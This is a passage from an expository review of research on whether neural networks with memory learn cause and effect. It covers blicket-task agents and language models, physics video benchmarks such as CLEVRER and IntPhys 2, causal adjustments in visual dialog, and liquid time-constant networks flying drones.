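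The agent is an LSTM trained by reinforcement learning on many graphs. For the test, Dasgupta and colleagues froze its weights and used 408 graphs that had not appeared in training, even with their variables relabeled. Frozen weights can't store anything about a new graph, so whatever the agent learns about it must be in the LSTM's state. Without that state, the agent could use at most its latest trial. A control learner without an LSTM earned an average reward of 0.08, about what it would get by avoiding the variable at −5 and guessing among the rest. The control also used a different training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the LSTM, but the argument for memory doesn't depend on it.

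In the observational version, agents could not set variables. The most successful one could instead choose a variable and see a case in which it happened to equal 5. The researchers compared this agent with a calculation that used the exact correlations but treated setting a variable as if it were observing it. Suppose that P lowers Q. If Q is observed at −5, P is probably high, but setting Q to −5 leaves P near zero, so the calculation wrongly picks P. The agent earned significantly more than the calculation only when the variable in the quiz had a cause of its own, which is the only case in which observing and setting differ.

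This is surprising for an agent that had only observations to work with. A likely explanation is the way the training graphs were built. Dasgupta and colleagues kept their graphs free of loops by letting lower-numbered variables influence higher-numbered ones but never the reverse. A network trained on thousands of such graphs could learn this ordering and use it to tell causes from effects. Its success would then depend on an assumption learned in training, which would fail on graphs with a different ordering.

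Real interventions gave only a slight advantage on average, which may be due to chance. The advantage was clear when the variable in the quiz shared a hidden cause with another variable, a case in which observations are, in theory, not enough to work out the effect. In the counterfactual version, agents were quizzed on what would have happened in the last trial if a different variable had been set, with the same random disturbances. Agents that could use those disturbances earned more, but only when several variables would otherwise have tied. In every version, agents that chose what to test or observe did better than agents whose choices were random.

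In 2018, Pearl remarked that no learning machine in operation could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered. That stopped being true within about a year, at least for very small worlds. In its trials on a test graph, the agent had only set variables to 5, but in the quiz it had to predict what would happen at −5.

### How varied the training has to be

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, obtained a much less encouraging result with a virtual blicket machine and three objects. A causal overhypothesis is an abstract belief about what kinds of causal rule are possible. For example, someone who has learned that machines of a certain make always need two blickets will start by testing pairs. The researchers used a one-cause (disjunctive) rule, under which any blicket lights the machine, and a two-cause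 (conjunctive) rule, under which at least two blickets have to be on it together.

Agents with an LSTM clearly outperformed agents without memory when training covered every possible arrangement of rule and blickets. When Kosoy and colleagues withheld some arrangements from training, no agent did well on those. The agents could soon tell which kind of rule was in force but couldn't work out which objects were the blickets. They seem to have memorized the training arrangements instead of learning how to investigate a new one. Kosoy and colleagues say their task has only a handful of arrangements, which may be too few to learn a general method from, whereas the task used by Dasgupta and colleagues had 59,049 graphs.

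Another experiment used transformers that learned from recorded episodes. The maximum reward was 3, for classifying all three objects correctly. Transformers trained on recordings of random behavior received an average reward of 0.16, because random behavior often ended the exploration too soon. When the researchers forced 15 steps of exploration before the quiz, the reward rose to 2.37. A simpler imitator without memory received 0.04 under the same conditions. Memory therefore made a large difference, but only when it contained enough trials.

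*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of variety more directly. The agents trained by imitating recordings of an expert, without acting themselves. The expert first intervened on each of five variables, A to E, and then took the best action for raising a particular one. D never affected E, even indirectly, in the causal graphs used for training, but the strongest influence on E in the test graphs ran through D. An agent with a transformer as its memory experimented on the test graphs, found the link it had never seen and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more often than they matched simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever action had produced the highest value.

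These agents trained on 1,277 different graph structures. Agents trained on 428 still handled new structures to some extent, but those trained on 195 did poorly and showed signs of having memorized the training graphs. The smaller sets also left out more kinds of link, so the test differed more from the training. The network design was the same in each case, so whether it learned a general method for finding causes or memorized answers depended on what it trained on.

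The agents also needed to experiment at test time. Those that could only observe a new graph before acting earned much less, even on graphs of the kinds they had trained on. In that respect the results agree with Pearl. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that passive data can come from experiments. The results in a scientific paper are still experimental when somebody else reads them, and the text that language models learn from is full of experiments, debugging sessions and explanations of what went wrong. This argument doesn't extend to every recording. A human driver's actions depend on things that the recording may leave out, whereas the recordings here showed the expert testing every variable.

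Lampinen and colleagues also tried the idea on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In a word game, color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and the player could change one feature of an object to find out which mattered. The prompt contained four example games, and the feature that mattered in the test game had never mattered in the examples. Chinchilla could solve the test game only when the examples included some help. Explanations of the results and step-by-step reasoning each helped somewhat, and the two together worked most reliably.

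### Language models with the whole record in view

In 2023, language models still did badly on the blicket task itself. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that Google's LaMDA was largely unable to keep track of the evidence. The paper suggested that this kind of learning may require exploring the real world and may not be possible from language alone.

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, separated the possible reasons for such failures. They turned the task into a text game with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. A model could make up to 32 moves, placing an object on the machine or removing one each time. It then received the full history in its prompt and had to say whether each object was a blicket. The models did fairly well under the one-cause rule and considerably worse under the two-cause rule, especially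 with eight objects. An algorithm that always chose the most informative next move scored perfectly under both rules.

A model could fail because it ran poor experiments or because it drew the wrong conclusions from good ones. To separate these causes, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models records of the algorithm's trials, which rule out all but one explanation. Every model improved under the two-cause rule, which shows that poor experiments were part of the problem. Only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score, though it had at times explored less efficiently than random moves would have. Collecting good evidence and reasoning from it are evidently different abilities, and a model can lack either one even with a complete memory of the trials.

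The researchers had the models list many different hypotheses before starting, choose moves that would eliminate as many as possible, and cross them off as results came in. When the list was long enough, the models no longer did worse under the two-cause rule. They could reason about two causes acting together, but without this procedure they favored the more familiar rule.

GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that this preference comes from human writing, because adults show it too. Four-year-olds don't, and they accept a two-cause rule when the evidence points to one. But the models don't resemble adults in every way. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compared more than 20 language models with people on judgments about two causes of one effect. After learning that one cause was present, people tend to lower their belief in the other too little. The same kind of adjustment is needed for E in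 the example above. Most of the models did not share this weakness.

### Adults and language models in 2026

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models the same version of the task. Two of its four objects were causes, and the researchers replaced the word "blicket" with "nexiom" so that participants would not recognize the task. People and models could test any combination of objects for as long as they liked. To succeed, they had to name exactly the right objects and the right rule.

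| | One-cause rule | Two-cause rule | Average tests when successful, two-cause rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 (100%) | 22 of 24 (92%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 (96%) | 15 of 24 (63%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 (79%) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 24 (25%) | 7.5 |
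| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 (46%) | 1 of 24 (4%) | 12.0 |

GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules, and it needed slightly fewer tests under the two-cause rule. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models fell short of the top human performers under the two-cause rule, but no model could have beaten that group on accuracy, because they defined it as the participants who got everything right. The group's advantage in efficiency is more meaningful, since its members needed only 8.5 tests on average. DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini used even fewer in the trials they solved, but they solved less than half, perhaps because they tended to stop too early.

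Every model, like the adults, did worse under the two-cause rule. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, which they say leaves more explanations open and so takes more tests, but the logic of the task suggests otherwise. Suppose A and B are the causes and a learner tests each of the four objects alone. Under the one-cause rule, A and B light the machine and C and D don't, so the four tests settle which objects are causes. Under the two-cause rule, the machine stays dark all four times, and eleven explanations remain, because any two, three or four of the objects might be necessary.

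A learner could instead start with all four objects and leave out one at a time. Under the two-cause rule, the machine goes dark when A or B is missing and lights up when C or D is missing, so four tests again settle everything. Under the one-cause rule, it lights up every time, and eleven explanations remain. The two rules are mirror images, and neither is harder for a learner with no preference between them. This fits what GX-Chen and colleagues found: their algorithm needed about the same number of moves for each. The difficulty comes from starting with single objects, as most people and models do. Average adults moved only gradually from single objects to pairs, while the top performers soon turned to well-chosen combinations.

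The study also examined whether it matters who chooses the tests. A second group of adults watched a replay of the first group's tests and outcomes, so they had the same evidence. Under the two-cause rule, 45% of them identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed tests but then saw outcomes from somebody else's, and only 12% of them succeeded. People therefore learn more from a record when it shows the results of tests they chose themselves. Samiei and colleagues report that language models didn't consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, and the models in the earlier text game did better with an algorithm's record than with one of their own.

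GPT-5's result is good evidence that a language model can infer a simple cause from trials in its context window, and it counts against the suggestion that such learning can't come from language. But it covers a small range of cases, since the 24 trials for each rule were six arrangements repeated four times each. The models had also probably read descriptions of blicket experiments in training, and renaming the objects doesn't hide the puzzle's structure. Some of GPT-5's success may therefore come from familiarity with this type of puzzle, as Aloe's does. The comparison doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which would have little room to improve on GPT-5 with four objects. A machine that sometimes misfires, or one that follows a rule the psychologists never used, would test them better.

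## Questions about causes in video and in conversations about images

The evidence in a blicket task comes in separate trials, and each trial is an intervention. A video usually has no interventions and isn't divided into trials, so a network has to recognize the events before it can work out which ones caused which. A wrong answer about a cause may therefore mean only that the network missed what happened. Researchers can distinguish this from a failure to infer causes by asking the network both to describe the events in a video and to say what caused them.

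### Colliding objects

*CLEVRER* (2019) does this with short videos from a physics simulator, in which cubes, spheres and cylinders slide across a tabletop and collide. It has four types of question:

- Descriptive questions ask what happened, such as what color an object was.
- Explanatory questions ask which earlier event was responsible for a later one, such as a sphere hitting a green cube.
- Predictive questions ask what will happen after the video ends.
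- Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without one of the objects.

A descriptive question has one answer. The other types list several events, and the model has to judge each of them. Under the stricter of the two scoring rules that *PhysMind* (2026) describes, a question counts as correct only if every judgment is right. Ding and colleagues give these strict scores, in percent:

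| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| DCL (neural networks plus a logic engine) | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| Aloe | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| Aloe without object vectors | 74.9 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 32.4 |
| Aloe without attention | 45.4 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 9.9 |

MAC (memory, attention and composition) answers a question in steps. At each step it looks something up in the video and updates a memory that it carries to the next step. It answered 86% of the descriptive questions correctly, so it evidently recognized most of what happened, but it answered only about a quarter of the explanatory and counterfactual questions correctly.

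Part of that drop comes from the scoring, because a model that judges 70% of single events correctly will get four out of four right only about 24% of the time. MAC scored roughly 71%, 60% and 64% on the three harder question types in *CLEVRER* when each event was counted separately, where guessing gets 50%. So MAC had learned something about causes and outcomes, though much less than it had about appearances. Another network with an explicit memory did worse than MAC on all four question types in the same comparison.

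Two years later, Aloe, the network that applies attention to object vectors, tripled MAC's counterfactual score. Both networks can consult the whole video, so this comparison doesn't measure what memory contributes. The versions of Aloe with parts removed are more informative. When Ding and colleagues replaced attention with ordinary layers, the counterfactual score fell to about chance, and an LSTM did even worse. Another version, which could compare objects directly only within a frame and then could compare only whole frames, scored 55% on counterfactual questions. All these versions received the same history as input, so the difference came from whether the network could easily compare one object at one moment with another object at another moment.

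Aloe's 96% on explanatory questions is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than it looks. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, wrote a program that answers *CLEVRER* questions from the list of objects and events in each video. Without simulating anything, it reproduced the official answer to every explanatory option they checked. A model can therefore answer explanatory questions by tracing which collisions led up to an event. This rule can count a collision as responsible for an event that would have happened without it, and such a collision is not a cause in the interventional sense.

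The counterfactual questions do need an intervention, because the right answers come from running the simulator again without the object. Removing an object also lets other objects travel on and hit things they would otherwise have missed, so *PhysMind* warns against just crossing out the collisions that involved the missing object and keeping the others. Aloe probably could not have scored 76% without learning something about how objects move. But, as with the blicket puzzles, Aloe had trained on many worked answers, and the test videos came from the same simulator as the training videos. The score shows that a network with the right kind of access to its history can learn the physics of one tabletop from labeled examples. Tests with heavier objects or a sloping table would show how much of that knowledge carries over.

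### Tests built to defeat shortcuts

More recent tests are designed to make shortcuts useless. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) asks 793 multiple-choice questions about clips from cameras that people wore while cooking, climbing or playing ball. Each question comes in two versions, with the wrong options reworded and the order shuffled, and a model has to get both right. The researchers also removed the questions that a language model could answer in both versions without the video, about 39% of the total.

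People scored 85%, and the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 62%. Gemini got 76% on descriptive questions and 53% on the rest, a much wider gap than the one between people's 91% and 81%. Predicting what would happen next was especially hard for Gemini, which scored 45% while people scored 84%. These results date from June 2025, and the models received only 10 or 16 frames of each clip, so we can infer little about the strongest models of late 2026 from the size of the gap between Gemini and people.

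The test is also less causal than its name suggests. The two versions of a question share one video, so the pairing penalizes lucky guesses and sensitivity to wording, but a model can rely on the same misleading visual cue for both. Foss and colleagues acknowledge that some questions can be answered from a single frame, because the last frame of a clip often gives away what comes next. One of their counterfactual questions is whether a player who lost the ball would have another one available. Answering it requires noticing a second ball on the court, which is closer to description than to working out an effect.

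A stronger design changes the video and keeps the question the same. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* collects pairs of nearly identical videos for which the same question has opposite answers. *What-If World* (2026) applies the idea to models that generate video. Each model receives one starting image and two prompts that call for different outcomes, and graders judge the two videos separately and as a pair. For both actions and physics, all nine models scored higher on single videos than on pairs. A model can evidently produce two believable videos without correctly showing the effect of the intervention, which is the difference between them.

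*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses matched sets of four videos. In one set, a ball rolls down a path. It should roll straight on if the path is clear and bounce off if there is a brick obstacle. The set shows both outcomes with and without the obstacle, so two of the videos are possible and two are impossible. A model can't succeed by learning that straight paths are normal or that obstacles are suspicious, because each appears equally often in possible and impossible videos. It has to judge the ball's path together with whether there is an obstacle. Objects also go out of view for a while, behind something or because the camera turns away, so the model has to remember what was there.

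People judged 96% of the main set correctly, and 92% of a harder set whose answers are not public. Guessing gets 50%. Of the models that Bordes and colleagues tested, V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos, did best on the main set, with 57.5%. Its predecessor had scored 98% on the original IntPhys test, which uses simpler scenes, but scored only 54% on this test. Aloe's success with tabletop scenes might not carry over to more complex scenes either. Most of the language models that accept video did worse when given more frames.

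Scores from 2026 are not much higher, although they come from fairly small models and so don't show what the largest models can do. *ChronoVision* (2026), a method for teaching models to reason about the order of events, raised the score of Qwen 3.5 9B from 48.5% to 55.0%.

A model may contain information that doesn't show up in its answers. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal features. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes on several video models judged between 55% and 68% of the *IntPhys 2* videos correctly. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports a best score of 78% for a probe on V-JEPA 2, apparently under a different scoring rule, since several probes scored well below 50%. Shuffling the frames lowered the score by 24 points, and leaving only one frame lowered it by 61 points. So the useful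 information came from the sequence of frames rather than from a single image. However, a probe learns from labeled examples, and its success doesn't mean that the model uses the same information when it answers questions.

### Whether the contents of the memory matter

Long-term memory seems well suited to *IntPhys 2*, and *PhysMRV* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds one to several models. The memory stores scene descriptions, lists of events and physical rules drawn from 3,482 training videos. For each new video, the system retrieves three entries with similar events and asks the model to check the video against their rules. The model also receives a written description of the new video and a list of its events. The model's weights stay fixed.

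| Input to Qwen3-VL, besides the question | Score on *IntPhys 2* (%) |
|---|---|
| Video only | 49.9 |
| Three random memories | 49.8 |
| Three matching memories | 50.4 |
| Description of the current video | 52.2 |
| Full method | 54.0 |

On this test, describing the current video helped more than retrieving memories of other videos, although Wang, Hu and colleagues call retrieval the main driver of the improvement. Matching memories beat random ones by 0.6 points, or about six videos out of 1,012, which could easily be chance. On GRASP, another test of physical plausibility, matching memories beat random ones by four points, so the right memories sometimes help.

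Comparing right memories with wrong ones is a better test than comparing memory with no memory. In *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) made this comparison systematically. When a video model read from its memory, they intervened by replacing what it had retrieved with something else, and left the rest of the computation alone.

One model from Tiwari and colleagues predicts what a camera will record when it returns to a place. On videos from the collection that *CausalVQA* also uses, memory cut the model's error from 0.85 to 0.46. A memory of a different scene gave 93% of that improvement, and an average of memories from training gave all of it. Tiwari and colleagues think that reading from memory mostly repaired the model's internal features, and that what had happened earlier hardly mattered. The content of the memory mattered more for WorldMem,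 which generates scenes from the game Minecraft. WorldMem kept 94% of the benefit with a memory of another place on the same journey, but only 44% with one from a different journey through different terrain.

SAM 2, which tracks objects through a video, gave the opposite result. Its accuracy on a standard test fell from 0.93 to 0.18 when it was given the memory of a different object. At the moment an object reappeared, accuracy fell from 0.46 to zero. In this task, the current frame alone doesn't show which object to track, so the model has to rely on what it stored.

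These tasks are relevant to the argument that models learn about causes from memory, though none of them includes questions about causes. If a model's output would be the same with some other event in its memory, the model can't have learned anything from the event it stored. An improvement from adding memory is therefore not enough to show that a model learns from its past.

The same method can check a model's explanations. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy trained small models to name the frames and regions that supported each step of their reasoning. They then blacked out those regions and compared the effect with blacking out boxes of the same size elsewhere. On *CLEVRER*, blacking out the cited regions overturned 9.7% of the correct answers, compared with 4.5% for the random boxes. On videos of everyday life, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, even though the cited regions contained the right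 objects. The everyday result is less damning because the models had learned to cite objects in only two frames, and those objects stay visible for almost the whole video. Blacking out a cited object in every frame overturned 10.2% of the answers, compared with 5.5% for the corresponding random boxes. A model can therefore cite relevant evidence that its answer doesn't depend on.

### When the memory is a conversation

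In visual dialog, a model answers a series of questions about an image, and its memory is the conversation so far. It needs this memory to understand follow-up questions. If someone asks whether the man is wearing a hat and then asks "What color is it?", the model can only tell what "it" refers to from the earlier question.

Qi, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog*, argue that the conversation history should only help the model interpret the question. In their causal diagram, the history affects what the question means, and the question and the image then determine the answer. Most models of the time also fed the history directly into the component that chooses the answer. With that direct path, a model can rank candidates higher because they resemble earlier answers, for example by being short or mentioning the color red, and rely less on the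 image.

The researchers cut the direct path and kept the one that runs through the question. In the standard test, a model ranks 100 candidate answers, and its main score is higher when all the answers that human raters found suitable are near the top. Cutting the path raised this score for each of four existing models, from around 57 to between 60 and 62.

Removing a shortcut helped even on test images from the same source as the training images, where shortcuts normally work. This is probably because training rewarded only the one answer that a person had actually given, whereas the score also counts other suitable answers. Imitating the style of earlier answers helps more with matching that one answer than with scoring well. The improvement supports the claim that the direct path did harm, but it doesn't show that the models then learned how the question and the image cause the answer.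 To test that, one could change the history while keeping the meaning of the question fixed, and see whether the answers stay the same.

Qi and colleagues' other principle concerns a hidden confounder. They suggest that users' preferences influence both the questions and the answers, which creates spurious correlations in the training data. In their most successful remedy, the model averages over a learned dictionary of possible preferences. This raised the scores to above 70, a far larger gain than cutting the path produced. But this step also trained the model on the kind of human ratings that the main score is based on. Much of the gain may come from training on those ratings, so not all of it can be attributed to the causal correction.

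### Memory as a dictionary of contexts

The model averages over a dictionary of stored contexts so that its answer will depend less on the context it happens to be in, whereas a shortcut relies on that context. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (2020) does this for objects in photographs, using the back-door formula from the lamp and timer example.

Suppose that 10% of all photos show bathrooms, but 90% of photos with a hair dryer do. A sink appears in 80% of bathroom photos and 5% of the others, whether or not there is a dryer. A network trained on these photos will estimate that 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 72.5% of photos with a dryer also have a sink. If dryers were pasted into photos at random, only 10% of those photos would show bathrooms, so a sink would appear in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% of them. As with the timer, the formula calculates the second number from ordinary photos by using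 the overall shares of bathroom and other photos, 10% and 90%, as weights.

To do this, the network needs a list of contexts. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* builds one from its training images, with one entry for each category of object, such as toilets or chairs. Each entry is the average of the features the network computes for objects of that category. During training, the network looks at one object and predicts another nearby, while averaging over the list. An exact calculation would make a separate prediction for every entry and then average the predictions. To save time, the network averages the entries first and predicts once, which gives an approximation. Other systems scored higher at captioning images and answering questions about them when they used the resulting features.

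The method works only if the dictionary contains the real confounders. If the dictionary recorded only whether a photo was taken on a weekday, the averaging would leave the estimate at 72.5%, because weekdays have nothing to do with dryers or sinks. Toilets are a better entry because they usually indicate a bathroom, but many bathroom photos don't show one. A dictionary of object categories also leaves out everything that isn't an object, such as the photographer's habits. Better captions can't show whether the dictionary contains the important confounders, because captioning ordinary photos doesn't require the network to predict the effect of an intervention.

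A longer dictionary isn't necessarily safer either. According to *CausalPrune* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a valid set of contexts must meet two standard conditions. It must block every path by which a confounder could link the two variables, and it must not include anything that the supposed cause affects. A network that fills its dictionary with whatever appears in the training images checks neither condition.

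*Causal Attention* (2021) also stores a dictionary, but its entries don't have to be confounders. It uses Pearl's front-door formula, which is meant for cases where the confounder is unknown:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(z | X) Σ_x′ P(Y | z, x′) P(x′)

Here X is the input, Y is the answer, and z is the information that attention selects from the input. The formula combines what attention would select from this input with how that selection affects the answer, averaged over other inputs x′. The dictionary summarizes those other inputs from the training data. The formula does not include the hidden confounder, but it requires two conditions. The input must affect the answer only through what attention selects, and no hidden factor may influence both the selection and the answer. The first condition is doubtful in a typical transformer, where the input can also bypass each attention layer.

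Adjustments of this kind remain popular, and their assumptions are still easy to miss. Zheng and colleagues want to speed up models by discarding the parts of an image that don't affect the answer. If the question is about the color of a red car on a beach, a method based on correlations may keep the sand, because cars and beaches often appear together in training images. To correct for this, they adjust for the words of the question, which they assume are a sufficient set of contexts. But one of the confounding paths in their own diagram runs from one part of the image to another through the image they share, and the words of the question don't block it. Removing each part in turn and rerunning the model would avoid the problem, because that is an actual intervention on the input. However, it would take one run for every part of the image, and the adjustment is supposed to save that computation.

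## Whether one recurrent design learns causes by construction

The methods for images above add a causal formula to an existing network, and the formula works only if its assumptions hold. In *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argued that one kind of recurrent memory is already a causal model because of the equation that updates it. MIT News' announcement, *These neural networks know what they're doing*, reported that such networks learn the "true cause-and-effect structure" of a navigation task without any special setup. If so, choosing the right memory could supply the assumptions that a record of the past leaves out.

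### The liquid equation

The claim concerns liquid time-constant networks. An LSTM updates its state once per input, whereas the state of a liquid network changes continuously, according to a differential equation:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)] · x + f(x, I) · A

Here x is the state, I is the current input, f is a small neural network, and A is a list of learned numbers. The time constant τ sets how quickly the state fades when f is zero. When f is positive, f speeds up the fading and pulls the state toward A.

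In a single cell with τ = 2 seconds and A = 1, the state loses about 63% of its value every two seconds while f is zero. If a new input raises f to 1.5, the rate becomes 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 per second, and the state moves 63% of the way to its new resting value, 1.5/2 = 0.75, in half a second. The input therefore controls how long the cell retains past information, which is why the time constant is called "liquid".

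In a later announcement, *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, MIT EECS wrote that the network's parameters can change over time. But Zong, Bierly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* that the weights inside f stay fixed after training, and only the output of f varies. So a liquid network adjusts its memory in flight but doesn't learn new rules.

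Vorbach and colleagues tested a version called a neural circuit policy (NCP), which has four sparsely connected layers of liquid cells. This layout is inspired by the nervous system of a small worm.

### What Proposition 1 proves

The causal claim starts from a resemblance to dynamic causal models, which neuroscientists use to study how brain regions influence one another. A simple one has this form:

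dx/dt = (M + I · B) · x + C · I

In this equation, x is the activity of the brain regions and I is an input, such as a picture the experimenter shows. M describes the fixed connections between regions, B describes how the input changes those connections, and C describes the input's direct effect on the regions. *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020), which introduced the design, suggested only that its equation "might resemble" a dynamic causal model.

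Proposition 1 of the 2021 paper states that a liquid network can account for internal and external interventions and therefore forms a dynamic causal model. The proof has two parts. One shows that the equation has a unique solution, so the same starting state and the same inputs always lead to the same later states. The other derives counterparts of B and C. For one cell with f = tanh(ux + wI + b), where u, w and b are learned weights, they are:

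C = w(1 − f²)A, B = −w(1 − f²)[1 + 2uf(A − x)]

C measures how strongly a change in the input affects the state when the state is at zero. B measures how much a change in the input alters the state's effect on its own later values.

The mathematics is sound, but the coefficients describe the network's own state, not the environment that the claim is about. Both parts of the proof hold for any weights, including random ones, so an untrained network satisfies Proposition 1 as well as a trained one, even though it has learned nothing about drones or targets.

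Training doesn't guarantee that a liquid network learns the true causes either. Different causes can produce the same records, as with the lamp and the bell, and training on those records gives the network the same coefficients whichever causes produced them.

Part of the trouble is that Vorbach and colleagues apply the word "intervention" to the network's inputs in general. An experimenter who chooses a picture sets the input from outside, but a drone's camera image depends on where the drone has flown, the light and much else, so for the network it is an observation. Treating it as an intervention erases the difference between observing an input and setting it. Their claim that training yields a causal model has the same weakness. They show how to run the equation backward to work out how each weight should change, but those changes only bring the network's commands closer to the recorded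 ones.

The proof also gives little reason to think that rival designs are less causal. An LSTM's last state and its input likewise determine its next state. Its forget gate depends on the input and multiplies the old state, which is roughly what B does. Vorbach and colleagues reply that LSTMs have no direct relation to dynamic causal models, but a difference in form doesn't show that one network learns causes and the other cannot. They exclude plain neural differential equations because these have no input term, but the ODE-RNN, one of the rivals in their experiments, does receive inputs.

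*Simulation Intelligence (2021)* accepts that liquid networks have the properties of a causal model, but warns that they leave assumptions and confounders implicit, whereas a structural causal model spells them out. Nobody can check an assumption hidden in the weights. It remains plausible that the liquid equation might make training more likely to settle on rules that follow causes, but this weaker claim needs to be tested by experiment.

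### Simulated drones

Vorbach and colleagues trained networks to fly a simulated drone from camera images by imitating an autopilot. The three tasks were flying to a red cube, chasing a moving target, and "hiking" along a series of markers. The study compared the NCP with an LSTM and with an ODE-RNN and a CT-GRU, two recurrent networks that also work in continuous time. These four networks had similar numbers of weights. The researchers also tested a convolutional network (CNN) without memory.

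The researchers first measured how closely each network's commands matched the pilot's on recorded flights, on a scale where −1 is perfect agreement. They then ran rollouts, in which the network flew the drone and its commands determined the next camera image. On recorded hikes through a forest, the ODE-RNN matched the pilot more closely than the NCP, scoring −0.90 to the NCP's −0.68, but in rollouts it completed only 4% of its hikes, while the NCP completed 30%. In a rollout, a small error changes the next image and can grow, whereas an error on a recorded flight has no effect on later images.

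The success rates in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks*, in percent of 50 rollouts, include weather that was absent from training:

| Network | Cube, clear | Cube, fog | Cube, heavy rain | Chase, clear | Chase, fog | Chase, heavy rain | Hike, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (no memory) | 36 | 6 | 2 | 50 | 42 | 28 | 0 |
| LSTM | 24 | 22 | 4 | 66 | 62 | 44 | 2 |
| ODE-RNN | 18 | 10 | 2 | 52 | 42 | 44 | 4 |
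| CT-GRU | 40 | 8 | 32 | 38 | 36 | 42 | 0 |
| NCP | 48 | 40 | 60 | 78 | 52 | 54 | 30 |

The NCP has a large lead on the hike and on flights to the cube in heavy rain, but its lead is less secure elsewhere. MIT News highlighted chasing a target through a rainstorm, where the NCP succeeded in 27 flights and the next-best networks in 22, a difference that could easily be chance. In fog, the LSTM did better than the NCP at chasing the target. The NCP also reached the cube more often in heavy rain than in clear weather, which is hard to explain except as luck and gives an idea of how much these figures vary.

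Memory by itself did not always improve results. In clear weather, the CNN, which has no memory, reached the cube more often than the LSTM or the ODE-RNN did. Memory was more useful when something hid the cube for part of the flight. The networks with memory succeeded in 20% to 32% of those flights, compared with 4% for the CNN.

Vorbach and colleagues credit the NCP's success on the hike to its causal structure. But the NCP differs from the other networks in both its sparse wiring and its equation, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Testing an LSTM with the same wiring, or a densely connected liquid network, would have shown which mattered.

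### What saliency maps can show

The paper's other evidence comes from saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of a picture a network responds to most. Vorbach and colleagues made theirs with VisualBackProp, a method that traces strong responses in a network's image-processing (convolutional) layers back to the pixels that produced them. The NCP's maps highlighted the red cube, while the other networks' maps often highlighted other things. The researchers took this as support for their theory and described the NCP's attention to the target as the cause of its navigation.

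A highlighted cube is weak evidence for that. The map shows where the image layers respond strongly, but a strong response need not affect the command. Even if it does, the network may produce the wrong command, such as turning left when it should turn right. The NCP attended to the cube and still failed to reach it in about half of its clear-weather flights. A more informative test would be to change the highlighted pixels and see whether the command changes. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy ran a similar test on video models, and most answers did not change when they removed the regions that the models had cited.

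Success in rollouts under changed conditions is better evidence. If a network has learned to steer by the light on the trees, heavy rain should throw it off course, while a network that steers by the cube might still reach it. Such a test can show that a network relies on the right part of the image, but not that it could predict what would happen if somebody moved the cube or changed the drone's motors.

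Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid AI for embodied robotics*, take a similar view of liquid controllers in general. They consider saliency maps useful for finding faults but not enough to show that a robot is safe. They also say that liquid states do not provide counterfactual reasoning, the third of Pearl's levels.

### Real flights

In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) moved the tests outdoors. They trained networks on recordings of a human pilot flying a real drone toward targets in the woods. Each network then made 40 attempts to reach a red camping chair in each of four places. One of these, a patio, had the least familiar background and contained other chairs, some of them red. CfC is a liquid design that replaces the differential equation with a faster approximate formula.

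| Network | Training woods (%) | Other woods (%) | Lawn (%) | Patio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.5 | 92.5 | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5 | 82.5 | 17.5 | 25 |
| NCP | 100 | 95 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| CfC | 85 | 95 | 90 | 67.5 |

The patio comes closest to testing whether the networks learned causes, because "fly toward something red" no longer works there. Both liquid networks clearly beat the LSTM on the patio. CfC also reached the chair in nine of ten attempts from 20 meters, twice the usual training distance, while the LSTM failed every time. But on the lawn, the LSTM did slightly better than the NCP, and CfC and the NCP were 32.5 points apart. Chahine and colleagues describe this level of robustness as exclusive to liquid networks, a description that fits CfC much better than the NCP.

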